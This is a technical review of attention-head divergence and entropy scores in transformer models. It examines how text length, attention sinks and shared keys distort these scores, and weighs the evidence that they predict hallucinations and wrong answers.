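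The other half of the argument is the no-op idea, that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply at a token. If all 12 heads in a BERT layer attend only to the separator, the divergence between them is zero. It rises to 0.29 nats if one head attends to a verb instead, and to 1.59 if six heads attend to six different words. Under these conditions, the score would roughly track how many separate things the layer is retrieving, which is a reasonable notion of work.

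The conditions may not hold everywhere, though. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (Sharma, Fard and colleagues, 2022) found that the heads of a BERT model trained on Java code paid little attention to the special markers and much more to identifiers and to separators such as semicolons. A program contains many semicolons, so idle heads might well attend to different ones and disagree while doing nothing.

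Premise 1 is false if heads can read from different places and still add the same thing, or read from the same place and add different things. The translation experiments give some reason to doubt it. The positional reward raised the positional score from 0.007 to 0.219, and even though that score has faults, an increase this large means attention had changed a great deal. But the disagreement between the heads' outputs barely changed, going from 0.881 to 0.882. A head can also attend very selectively without its attention mattering to the prediction, as Gupta and colleagues found for one head of their model.

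Premise 2 fails if the model spreads one job over several heads. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's best single head identified 34.5 per cent of the grammatical links between words, against 26.3 per cent for a trivial rule, while a weighted combination of all the heads reached 61 per cent. Near-copies of a head also distort the score. If a layer has two sharp heads that attend to different positions, its cross-head divergence is 0.69. Replacing one of them with three identical copies, each contributing a third of the original output, lowers the score to 0.56, even though the layer still adds the same vector to the residual stream.

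Premise 3 could fail because the score may vary with something like the number of visible positions, as it did in the comparison of Paris with Myanmar. A researcher who compared an early token with a late one would then be comparing their places in the text.

Premise 4 needs more support than a few tokens where disagreement and work occur together. If all 12 heads shifted their attention from the separator to the same crucial word, the whole layer would be doing work, but the divergence between heads would still be zero. Premise 4 is the only premise about work, and testing it requires a measure of work that doesn't come from the attention weights, such as how much the model's output changes when someone disables the heads at a given token.

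## How much of a score comes from the way it is measured?

Two tokens can get different scores even though the heads treat them alike. The scores also depend on how many positions are visible, how much attention goes to a sink, how the heads share parameters and how a researcher combines layers. The third premise in the previous section is true only if none of this explains the differences between tokens. Simple calculations show how large each distortion can be, and most of the distortions can be at least partly corrected.

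### Length

A head that always puts all its weight on the previous token has zero entropy, so its concentration score is log T, where T is the number of visible positions. The score is 4.6 nats when T is 100 and 6.9 when T is 1,000. The later token scores 50 per cent higher even though the head does the same thing in both places.

If two heads each put all their attention on a different position, each head's weight differs from the mean by 0.5 at those two positions and matches it everywhere else. The mean absolute deviation per position is therefore 1/T, where T is the number of positions. As T grows from 100 to 1,000, this deviation falls from 0.01 to 0.001, while the cross-head divergence stays at 0.69.

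Cross-head divergence depends on sequence length. Softmax gives every new position a share of the weight, so a head's highest-scoring position can lose weight as the sequence grows, even if its lead in score stays the same. Suppose each of two heads gives a different position a query–key score 5 points above all the others. That position gets 60 per cent of the head's weight when there are 100 positions but only 13 per cent when there are 1,000, so the divergence between the two heads falls.

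| Score | Fixed weights, 100 positions | Fixed weights, 1,000 | Fixed preferences, 100 | Fixed preferences, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average concentration score | 4.6 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| Cross-head divergence | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Average entropy divided by log T | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

*LM-Infinite* (2023) proves a general version of the second case. If all of a head's query–key scores lie between −B and B, its entropy is at least log T − 2B. Its concentration score therefore can't exceed 2B, however long the text gets.

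*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) plots the attention entropy of every head in a model adapted to longer texts. Most heads had the same entropy at all positions, so their concentration scores must rise with log T. In the lower layers, entropy stayed close to its maximum, which keeps concentration scores near zero.

The usual correction for text length is to divide entropy by log T, but the resulting ratio still changes with length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that, for softmax attention with bounded scores, the ratio approaches 1 as the text grows. This makes later tokens look more diffuse, as in the last row of the table. For a head that always splits its attention evenly between two positions, the ratio falls from 0.15 at 100 positions to 0.10 at 1,000. Later tokens then look more focused, so no single formula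 corrects both heads.

Comparisons are safer between tokens from different texts that have the same number of visible positions. Within one text, only neighbouring tokens have nearly the same number. Going from 900 to 1,000 visible positions changes log T by 0.1, while going from 10 to 110 changes it by 2.4. Li, Wu and colleagues controlled for this more loosely by repeating an analysis on the first 512 tokens of each response, and concluded that length and position had produced part of their original pattern.

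Training sequence length also complicates comparisons between models. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on longer sequences have lower attention entropy, even when all the models read texts of the same length.

### Why attention sinks form

A head's weights have to sum to one, so the head can't attend to nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a widely discussed explanation: when no position is relevant, the surplus weight collects on uninformative tokens, called sinks, often the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* by training models with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one. No sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters.

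Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are also useful. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Attention to a sink slows the blending. The researchers changed a single word in the input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they left out the marker that normally opens the text and serves as the sink.

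Sinks might form even if they weren't useful, though. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) proved that training a simplified version of one head pushes its attention onto a single position, although many flatter distributions would also solve the task. This is a reason not to treat sharp attention as evidence that a task needed it.

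Attention sinks also don't seem to share a single mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting components and shows that disrupting any of them weakens, removes or moves it. But other models have sinks even though they lack at least one of these components.

### How common sinks are in current models

Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that place, on average, more than 80 per cent of their attention on the first token. These made up 46 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. On a typical prompt, almost 80 per cent of all attention in the largest model went to the first token.

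Some newer models can avoid this. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate, a learned value between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A head can then contribute almost nothing without using a sink. Average attention to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in one layer from 83 to 4 per cent.

Qwen3.5 uses this gate, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Kimi K3 does too, according to Rizwan, Salam and Uddin's *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the gate's effect in models of about a million parameters, so the effect may depend on model size.

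A divergence score could describe only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers. The other 69 replace softmax attention with a running memory of fixed size, so they have no attention distributions of the kind defined here.

### What a sink does to the scores

Suppose every head puts the same share *s* of its attention on the sink. Let qₕ be head h's attention over the other positions, rescaled to sum to one, and let q̄ be the average of qₕ across heads. At each position j other than the sink, head h's weight is (1 − s)qₕ(j) and the mean weight across heads is (1 − s)q̄(j).

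In the KL divergence of the head from the mean, the sink contributes s log(s/s), which is zero. Everywhere else, the factor 1 − s cancels inside the logarithm but remains in front of it. The result, a case of the chain rule for KL divergence, is

D = (1 − s) × (1/H) Σₕ KL(qₕ ‖ q̄)

If the two sharp heads from earlier both put 90 per cent of their attention on the same sink, their divergence drops from 0.62 nats to 0.062. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights restores the divergence to 0.62.

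If the sink's share at one token falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the divergence doubles to 0.124, although each head distributes the rest of its attention as before. The effect can be larger between models. In the layer where gating cut the sink's share from 83 to 4 per cent, the factor 1 − s rises from 0.17 to 0.96. If the heads had equal sink shares and nothing else changed, their divergence would be 5.6 times as high.

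A sink distorts entropy and concentration scores too. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 positions has an entropy of 6.9 nats. If it puts 90 per cent on a sink and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, its entropy falls to 1.0 and its concentration score rises from 0 to 5.9. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, saw a related effect when they split long contexts into pieces that a model read separately. Attention entropy rose sharply at later tokens, then fell when they gave all the pieces a shared opening to serve as a sink, which could be as simple as line breaks. The model's answers also improved, so the change was more than an artefact, but the entropy had responded to something other than the content of the text.

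Heads usually differ in how much attention they give the sink. If head h gives it sₕ, the chain rule splits the divergence in two:

D = D_sink + (1/H) Σₕ (1 − sₕ) KL(qₕ ‖ q*)

D_sink is the cross-head divergence after merging all non-sink positions into one, so it measures only disagreement about the sink's share. The distribution q* is the average of the qₕ, weighted by each head's attention outside the sink. Suppose two heads give the sink 0.99 and 0.50 of their attention and distribute the rest in the same proportions. D is then 0.19, three times its value for the two sharp heads that shared a sink and disagreed about nearly everything else. Removing the sink would reduce it to zero.

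Whether removing the sink corrects the score depends on the question being asked. If heads put most of their attention on the sink when they are inactive, differences in sink share could show which heads are active, and removing the sink would discard that information.

Rescaling can also magnify noise. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B whose entropy stayed below 0.00001 nats. At that entropy, a head places less than a millionth of its weight outside its main position. If that position is the sink, removing it and rescaling turns this tiny remainder into a full distribution that counts as much as any other head's. Reporting the two terms of the formula separately is better, because the second term weights each head by how much attention it places outside the sink.

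Researchers also have to find all the sinks, because dropping only the first position would leave others in. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found further sinks, mainly in middle layers, that take smaller but still significant shares of attention.

The layer where the main sink starts can also affect a score, and it can vary between texts. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, ran 50 prompts of 64 tokens through Qwen3-8B, and the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 of them and at layer 7 for the other 40. A score from layer 5 would differ between the two groups for that reason alone. The effect would be easy to allow for if the starting layer were fixed by a model's depth and architecture, as *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes it. With 256 tokens, the sink formed at layer 7 for 499 of 500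 texts, so this problem may mostly affect short texts.

### Positional heads and shared keys

Some heads attend to a position whatever it contains. Suppose 8 of a layer's 32 heads always attend to the previous token and the other 24 to the first token. The cross-head divergence is 0.56 nats from the third token onwards, but zero at the second, where the previous token is also the first. This constant amount doesn't affect the ranking of later tokens, but it does affect comparisons between layers or models. The pattern also makes heads appear to agree at the start of every text.

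One way to estimate the background is to run the trained model on random tokens, which removes the meaning that some attention depends on but leaves purely positional patterns in place. Most sinks also remain. Gu and colleagues found that the share of heads with a sink in Llama 3 8B fell only from 99 to 91 per cent. Repeating a single token is a worse control, because every position then has the same vector and the sink disappears in Llama and Mistral models.

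Shared keys can also lower the score, though less obviously. In grouped-query attention, several heads use the same keys and values and differ only in their queries. The baseline model of Qiu and colleagues has 32 heads but only 4 sets of keys. If the heads in each group attended identically, the cross-head divergence could not exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats, instead of log 32, or 3.47. Heads in a group can still attend differently because their queries differ, so the real effect is probably smaller. The compensation identity splits the total divergence into the divergence between the groups' means and the average divergence within groups, and a study could report both.

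The number of heads matters even without shared keys. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) finds that heads differ more from each other in a new type of attention than in the standard one. But the new design normally has half as many heads, each twice as wide, so the paper also tests a standard model with that layout. This change alone did not reproduce the difference.

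### Very small weights

Programmers often add a tiny constant to keep zero weights from producing infinite values. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) adds 10⁻¹² inside the logarithm when calculating entropy. This is harmless because the formula multiplies each logarithm by its weight, so weights near zero contribute almost nothing to the result.

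The divergence score for two heads can depend heavily on the small constant a program adds to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose each head puts all its attention on a different position, and the program adds the constant to both weights in the ratio. The KL divergence is 27.6 nats with a constant of 10⁻¹² but 13.8 nats with 10⁻⁶, even though the heads are the same in both cases.

*Analysis of Self-Attention Head Diversity for Conformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) rejected KL divergence between heads as a training reward because maximising an unbounded quantity would make training unstable. Cross-head divergence is bounded, so it largely avoids this instability.

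Pairwise KL divergence can still be informative when other things are equal. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) measured it in each layer of three image models with the same architecture but different training. The model trained to fill in hidden parts of images had large divergences between heads in every layer. Because all three models have the same number of heads, head count can't explain any difference between this model and the other two, although tiny attention weights may exaggerate the difference.

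### Combining layers

A divergence score averaged over layers may mostly reflect only a few of them. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and the heads in every layer would have a divergence of 0.62 without a sink. The first four layers have no sink, but in the other 28 a sink takes 90 per cent of each head's attention, which lowers the divergence to 0.062. The average over the model is then 0.13, and the first four layers supply 59 per cent of it.

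Differences between layers can also be stable features of a model and have little to do with the text. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) maps average entropy by layer and head for two sizes of Qwen3 with the same number of layers and heads. The two maps look very similar, while the map for Llama 3.2 1B looks different. The paper links the pattern to architecture, but the two Qwen3 models may also share much of their training.

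Layers with different types of attention are even harder to combine. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) points out that its two types of attention have different maximum entropies, one set by the length of the prompt and the other by the length of a region within the prompt.

The remedy is to compare tokens within a layer first, for example by subtracting the layer's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. Yang and Song used a strict version of this to test whether a model's internal vectors reveal that a sink is about to form, since a predictor could succeed just by learning to identify the layer. When they pooled predictions across models and layers, information from the vectors improved average precision, a measure of ranking, by 0.078 for sinks that formed within the next four layers. When they ranked prompts only against others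 in the same model and layer, the estimated change was −0.021, with an interval that included zero. Under this stricter comparison, the vectors still improved predictions of sinks that formed within two layers.

Averaging scores across layers by head number makes no sense either. *RealFormer* (2020) notes that the order of heads within a standard layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next.

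### Changing the metric

If a finding depends on KL divergence's sensitivity to small weights, it should weaken under a measure that is less sensitive to them. The differential transformer paper uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two heads' lists of weights and barely responds to small weights.

Agreement between two metrics doesn't rule out a distortion that affects both. If two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on a shared sink and the other 0.1 on different positions, their cross-head divergence is a tenth of what it would be without the sink. Their cosine distance falls from 1 to 0.012, a factor of about 80, so switching to cosine distance would make the problem much worse.

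Any metric also needs a baseline for what counts as a large value. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) measures differences in attention between models. It treats a Jensen–Shannon divergence as large only if it exceeds the divergence between two models that have the same structure, size and training data but slightly different training strategies. For cross-head divergence, one could similarly check how much a token's score varies between near-identical models before interpreting differences between tokens.

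### The same score on a model with random weights

Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's classification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes testing them by replacing the model's trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or layer by layer, and generating the maps again. If a map barely changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed this test.

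Measures based on attention can pass a test that randomizes the model's weights. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that its maps deteriorated as the weights of the attention layers became random.

Some methods for studying language models have also failed this test. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal vectors into supposedly interpretable features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Pythia models and to random versions of the same models, and in many settings the features got similar interpretability scores. By contrast, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies heads by the relations between words that their weights encode. It found 250 such heads among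 the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL and only 5 among random matrices. In five other models, none of the random matrices qualified.

Neither outcome is final, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task, and guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed for the purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends calculating the p-value as (1 + k)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random models and k is how many of them match or exceed the trained model's result. A single random model is too few, because the lowest possible p-value is then 0.5. With 99 random models, it is 0.01.

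Checking whether the trained model's average cross-head divergence is higher than a random model's would not be enough. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) suggests that a random head acts as a noisy version of uniform attention, and the size of the noise greatly affects the divergence. Suppose 32 heads have independent, normally distributed query–key scores in a long text. If the standard deviation is 1, the divergence is about 0.47 nats, over seven times the 0.062 of the two sharp heads that share a sink. If it is 0.3, the divergence is about 0.04. It is more useful to check whether the random model ranks the same tokens highly or predicts errors equally well. If it does, the trained model's score probably reflects length or repeated words.

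Beating a randomly initialised model would still prove little, because such a model lacks some basic results of training. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) found no attention sinks, or concentrations of attention on particular tokens, in a randomly initialised model with 468 million parameters. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 of 20,000 steps. *S³* (2026) measured attention entropy in saved versions of Pythia-1.4B and found that it fell only in roughly the first 2 per cent of training. A score could therefore beat the random baseline just by detecting sinks. A version of the model saved after that early fall would be a harder baseline to beat, as would the fully trained model on random tokens.

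Nobody appears to have published a test of cross-head divergence in a model with random weights. The closest result, in *Value Residual Learning*, is about how much attention each token receives over a whole text, so it doesn't show whether heads with random weights would disagree at the same tokens as trained heads.

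## Do the scores predict errors and uncertainty?

A score that depends partly on text length or attention sinks can still predict errors, as long as it is consistently higher or consistently lower when the model is about to make an error. The predictive claim is therefore the easiest of the three to support. There is a good deal of evidence for it, but very little comes from cross-head divergence. Most studies use concentration scores, the entropy of single heads, or the attention a head gives to one position.

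### Disagreement about an image

Li, Liu and colleagues ran the closest direct test, on models that describe images. They mostly used LLaVA-1.5-7B and photographs from COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. They counted a word as hallucinated if it named an object that the photograph's labels did not include.

They grouped the tokens by cross-head divergence over image positions and calculated the average output entropy in each group, separately for real and hallucinated objects. Groups with higher divergence had higher output entropy, meaning more uncertainty about the next word, for both kinds of object. These groups also contained a larger share of hallucinated objects.

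This supports the predictive claim, but it's hard to tell how strongly. Li and colleagues report small p-values, which a weak relationship can also produce if there are enough tokens, and they give no AUROC for divergence. At similar levels of divergence, hallucinated objects still had higher output entropy than real ones, so output entropy carries information about hallucination that divergence lacks. They don't test whether divergence helps separate real from hallucinated objects once output entropy is known. If it doesn't, there is little reason to calculate divergence, because output entropy is easier to get.

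A word's position in the description could also explain part of the result. Li and colleagues found that the image's share of attention fell as the model wrote, and that hallucinated objects mostly appeared late. Their divergence score rescales each head's image weights to sum to one, so late in a description it may magnify the little image attention that remains. Divergence and hallucination could then be correlated just because both are higher near the end. Comparing tokens at similar positions in their descriptions would test this.

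### Changing the attention

Li and colleagues also intervened using AFIP, which changes query–key scores while the model generates text. In each layer from the fifth onwards, AFIP selects the heads that respond most strongly to the image. For each image position, it averages the absolute sizes of those heads' scores, subtracts a penalty for how much they vary, and adds the result to the score of every head in the layer at that position. It also adds a fraction of the image scores from the recent token that the current token attends to most. A gate turns off both additions for any head whose strongest text score exceeds its strongest image score by more than a set threshold.

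In a test on 500 images, AFIP reduced hallucinated objects as measured by CHAIR, a standard metric. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of descriptions containing at least one hallucinated object (sentence-level CHAIR) fell from 55.4 to 16.8 per cent. Across five models, it fell from 46.9 to 17.5 per cent on average. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated also fell on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 14.4 to 4.4 per cent, so the model wasn't just mentioning fewer objects. It may have become more cautious about which ones it mentioned, and CHAIR doesn't penalise leaving out real objects. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the image, average accuracy rose only from 84.9 to 87.1 per cent.

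The drop in hallucination is large, but it may have little to do with agreement between heads. AFIP raises the scores of image positions but not text positions, so it also strengthens attention to the image as a whole. Suppose a head gives the image 20 per cent of its attention. Adding 1 to its score at every image position raises that share to 40 per cent without changing the pattern within the image. Doing this to every head would leave the divergence over image positions unchanged. It would have been a good control, because if it reduced hallucination as much as AFIP did, agreement between heads would not explain the drop.

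It isn't even clear that AFIP makes the heads agree. At any image position, the head correction adds the same number to every head's score, so the gap between two heads' scores there stays the same. What happens to the divergence depends on where the heads start:

| Weights of two heads on two image positions | Divergence before | Divergence after adding 2.2 to the first position |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.90) | 0.37 | 0.19 |
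| (0.10, 0.90) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Li and colleagues show examples in which attention looks more focused after the correction, but they don't report the divergence after it.

Without the head correction, AFIP left a hallucinated object in 49.6 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions, not much better than with no intervention. The figure was 19.3 per cent without the scores from recent tokens and 22.6 per cent without the gate. So the head correction accounts for most of the reduction in hallucination. However, the only part of it that responds to disagreement is the penalty for variation, and changing the weight on that penalty barely changed the results. I think the boost to the image matters more than agreement does, though only the missing control could settle it.

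### Two theorems about disagreement

Li and colleagues also offer two theorems to explain why disagreement would lead to errors. The first puts an upper limit on the Rademacher complexity of a simplified one-layer transformer. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. The higher it is, the weaker the guarantee that good results on training data will carry over to new data.

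For each head, let aₕ be the largest allowed size of its value matrix multiplied by the largest allowed size of its combined query–key matrix. With ā as the average of the aₕ, the limit is proportional to

√(Σₕ aₕ²) = √(Hā² + Σₕ (aₕ − ā)²)

For a given average, this is smallest when all the aₕ are equal. Li and colleagues conclude that more varied attention across heads weakens generalisation.

But aₕ depends on the sizes of matrices that stay fixed after training, not on where a head attends. It is therefore the same at every token, while divergence changes from one token to the next. Two heads with equally large matrices have equal aₕ but can attend to completely different positions, which gives a divergence of 0.69. Two heads with the same query–key matrix always attend identically, yet their aₕ differ if one has a larger value matrix. Equal aₕ can also give a higher limit than unequal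 ones. For example, values of 1 and 1 give 1.41, while 0.5 and 0.9 give 1.03.

The theorem also fails for some models. If the query–key matrices are close to zero, each head spreads its attention almost evenly and outputs roughly the average of the values. Such a model can still fit random labels to some extent, but its complexity under the theorem is close to zero.

The second theorem limits the gap between a model's average loss on training data and on new data. The limit gets tighter as each head's output carries more information about the correct next token. Li and colleagues take this to mean that heads should focus on the same things, but heads can be informative without doing so. For example, two heads could attend to different parts of a dog and both help the model produce the word "dog". They could also both attend to a patch of empty sky and contribute nothing.

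The proof fails exactly when heads agree. Its last step replaces the heads' joint information with the sum of the information each head carries alone. For two identical heads, that sum counts the same information twice, so the final limit is tighter than the earlier steps justify.

### Concentration scores and wrong answers

Other studies score each head separately instead of comparing heads with each other. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, Gijs van Dijk trained a logistic regression on each head's average concentration score to predict whether an answer was correct. The regression used a lasso penalty, which sets the weights of many heads to zero.

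The AUROC was well above 0.5 for every combination of model and dataset:

| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

Some of these results are less reliable than others. TruthfulQA supplied only 272 questions per run, fewer than the 672 heads in the Llama model. On TriviaQA, the Llama and Mistral results are identical in AUROC, accuracy and calibration error, including the reported spreads, which suggests a copying mistake. On GSM8K, the models had to stop after 256 tokens. If Qwen often reached this limit before giving its final number, a high AUROC could partly reflect how easy it is to recognise an unfinished solution.

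Van Dijk compared the method with published results for other detectors. On HotpotQA with Mistral, it reached 0.78, against 0.70 for a method that samples several answers and checks whether they mean the same thing, and 0.55 for perplexity, which uses only the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Unlike perplexity, which needs no training, the regression was trained on labelled answers. On TriviaQA, a trained regression on the model's internal vectors reached 0.850, slightly better than concentration scores.

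#### Length and shuffled labels

A regression on attention could succeed by picking up a simple feature such as answer length. Van Dijk checked several such features on TriviaQA and concluded they were close to chance or only weakly related to correctness. But the AUROC for answer length was 0.36. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking works in reverse, so ranking short answers above long ones would give 0.64, which is fairly useful for such a crude predictor.

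A concentration score can depend on answer length through log T. After a 30-token prompt, log T averages 3.5 over a 5-token answer and 3.8 over a 30-token answer. Length may account for some of the AUROC of 0.835, though probably not all of it. Comparing a regression trained on length alone with one trained on length and the concentration scores would show how much the scores add.

Van Dijk also shuffled the labels that mark answers as correct or incorrect. This should bring any predictor's score down to 0.5, unless information about the labels has leaked into the test. Van Dijk reports a score of 0.50 for answer length but none for the regression on attention, so this check doesn't rule out a leak in the main result.

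#### Before the answer begins

Concentration scores from the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the answer alone and 0.82 for both together. Much of the predictive power is therefore available before the model writes anything. Van Dijk suggests that some prompts are ambiguous or lack context. The scores might also just reflect the type of question, since some types are harder than others. Either way, the prompt scores can't show the token where the answer goes wrong, because the model hasn't written it yet.

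#### Removing the top heads

Van Dijk removed the scores of the 50 heads with the largest weights from the regression's inputs, and the AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.872. This shows that the remaining heads' scores contain much the same information. The language model still used all its heads, so the result doesn't show what would happen to its answers if those 50 heads stopped working.

The rise of 0.014 from dropping the heads is also too small to interpret. The main results list 0.835 for the same model and dataset, so the two versions of the baseline differ by 0.023, which is more than the rise.

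#### Which direction means trouble?

Van Dijk starts from the intuition that reliable knowledge may go with concentrated attention and uncertainty with diffuse attention. If so, wrong answers should have lower concentration scores. But Van Dijk also proposes that hallucinations arise when attention is highly concentrated on misleading tokens, in which case those wrong answers should have higher scores.

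The results favour the opposite prediction, at least for extreme scores. Van Dijk took the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores within each answer. Wrong answers had higher values at all three, and the difference was largest at the 99th percentile.

Answer length could also produce this pattern, because wrong answers on TriviaQA tended to be longer. A longer answer has a higher log T near its end and more tokens at which an extreme score can occur. Both can raise the top percentiles even if the heads behave no differently. Using each head's highest score also made the predictions worse, when it should have worked well if extreme scores were what predicted errors.

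Van Dijk also concludes that the extreme scores mostly fall on factual words, because 73 per cent of the words in the top 1 per cent were named entities. But named entities made up 67 per cent of all the words in the analysis (961 of 1,445), since trivia answers consist largely of names. The top 1 per cent is about 15 words, so it would contain 10 names if they were as common there as in the rest, and it contained 11. The better evidence is that named entities scored higher on average than other content words, but even that doesn't show that wrong names scored higher than right ones.

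### Testing on new subjects

If a high score had a stable meaning, a predictor trained on one kind of question should work on another. *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* tests this on a larger scale, with five models and up to 50,000 training questions from each of TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). The predictor's inputs are the Rényi entropies of single heads, averaged over the answer.

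The average AUROC was 0.88 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 0.76 when they came from different ones. Lookback Lens, an earlier method that compares how much attention goes to the prompt and to the model's own output, scored lower in both cases, at 0.86 and 0.70. Transfer depended heavily on the model, with an AUROC across datasets of about 0.80 for the three Qwen models and 0.68 for the two Llama models.

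As in van Dijk's study, the question alone was informative, with an average AUROC of 0.74, but results differed widely between datasets, from 0.60 on HotpotQA to 0.79 on the other two. The advantage over simple measures also varied. On the medical questions, the smaller Llama model's entropies reached 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the average probability of its answer tokens, which requires no training.

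The paper also gives a reason to expect high entropy to accompany errors. According to the paper, attention patterns with higher entropy are more sensitive to small changes in the query–key scores. Training should tend to disrupt sensitive patterns, so the patterns that survive should reflect things the model has learned well. High entropy at an answer would therefore suggest that the model is dealing with something it has learned less well.

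The step from sensitivity to entropy doesn't hold, though, because sensitivity first increases with entropy and then decreases. Softmax's sensitivity is zero when a head puts all its weight on one position. If the head spreads its attention evenly over *n* positions, the squared size of the sensitivity is (n − 1)/n², which is 0.25 for two positions, 0.09 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred, while entropy keeps rising. This argument therefore doesn't show whether high entropy is, in general, a bad sign.

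The direction was also inconsistent in the trained regressions, where high entropy counted towards a correct answer in some heads and against it in others. The paper acknowledges that its theory doesn't fully explain why.

### Signals in a few heads

An average over heads may miss a signal that only a few of them carry. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. Asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, the model wrongly mentioned a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. One head's attention to the preceding token was high throughout the answer but dropped sharply at "falcon".

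The same pattern appeared across many answers. For each layer, Vazhentsev and colleagues picked the head that gave the most attention to the preceding token on average. That head's attention to it was clearly lower in incorrect answers than in correct ones. When they averaged over all the heads in the layer instead, the difference largely disappeared.

They measured attention to a single position, but their result matters for cross-head divergence because that is also an average over heads. Suppose 31 of a layer's 32 heads attend to the first token and one attends to the preceding token. The divergence is 0.14 nats. If that one head shifts to the first token when the model makes an error, the divergence falls to zero, and if it shifts to a third position, the divergence stays at 0.14. So an error that shows up clearly in one head could lower the divergence or leave it unchanged, and someone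 watching for high scores would miss it either way.

Vazhentsev and colleagues turned the pattern into a detector that needs no labelled answers. It combines the selected heads' attention with token probabilities and carries low confidence forward from one token to the next. Across four models and three types of task, its average AUROC was 0.716, barely above the 0.710 for perplexity. It did better on a measure of how much answer quality improves when the most uncertain answers are removed. On this measure, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.413 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.330 without the attention weights in its formula.

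Most of the wrong answers that the detector rated as low in uncertainty were common misconceptions. This is expected if the detector measures uncertainty, because a model can repeat a popular myth with great confidence, and even a good measure of uncertainty can miss such errors.

In their comparison with trained detectors, transfer looks worse than the AUROC figures above suggest. On the same 0-to-1 measure, Lookback Lens scored 0.495 when trained on the dataset used for testing, but 0.166 when trained only on other datasets. The untrained detector scored 0.432 on the same tests.

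### What a trained regression can show

A regression can predict errors well even when a score doesn't mean the same thing in every head. Suppose head A has an entropy of 1 nat and head B has 3 when an answer is right, and the values are reversed when it is wrong. High entropy then signals an error in head A but a right answer in head B. Subtracting A's entropy from B's separates the answers perfectly, giving +2 for right and −2 for wrong, but the average entropy is 2 in both cases, so it can't predict errors.

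These regressions also can't detect disagreement between heads, because each head's entropy and concentration scores don't depend on whether the heads attend to the same position. An AUROC of 0.88 from single-head entropies is evidence that attention can predict errors. If anything, it makes disagreement look less necessary for predicting them.

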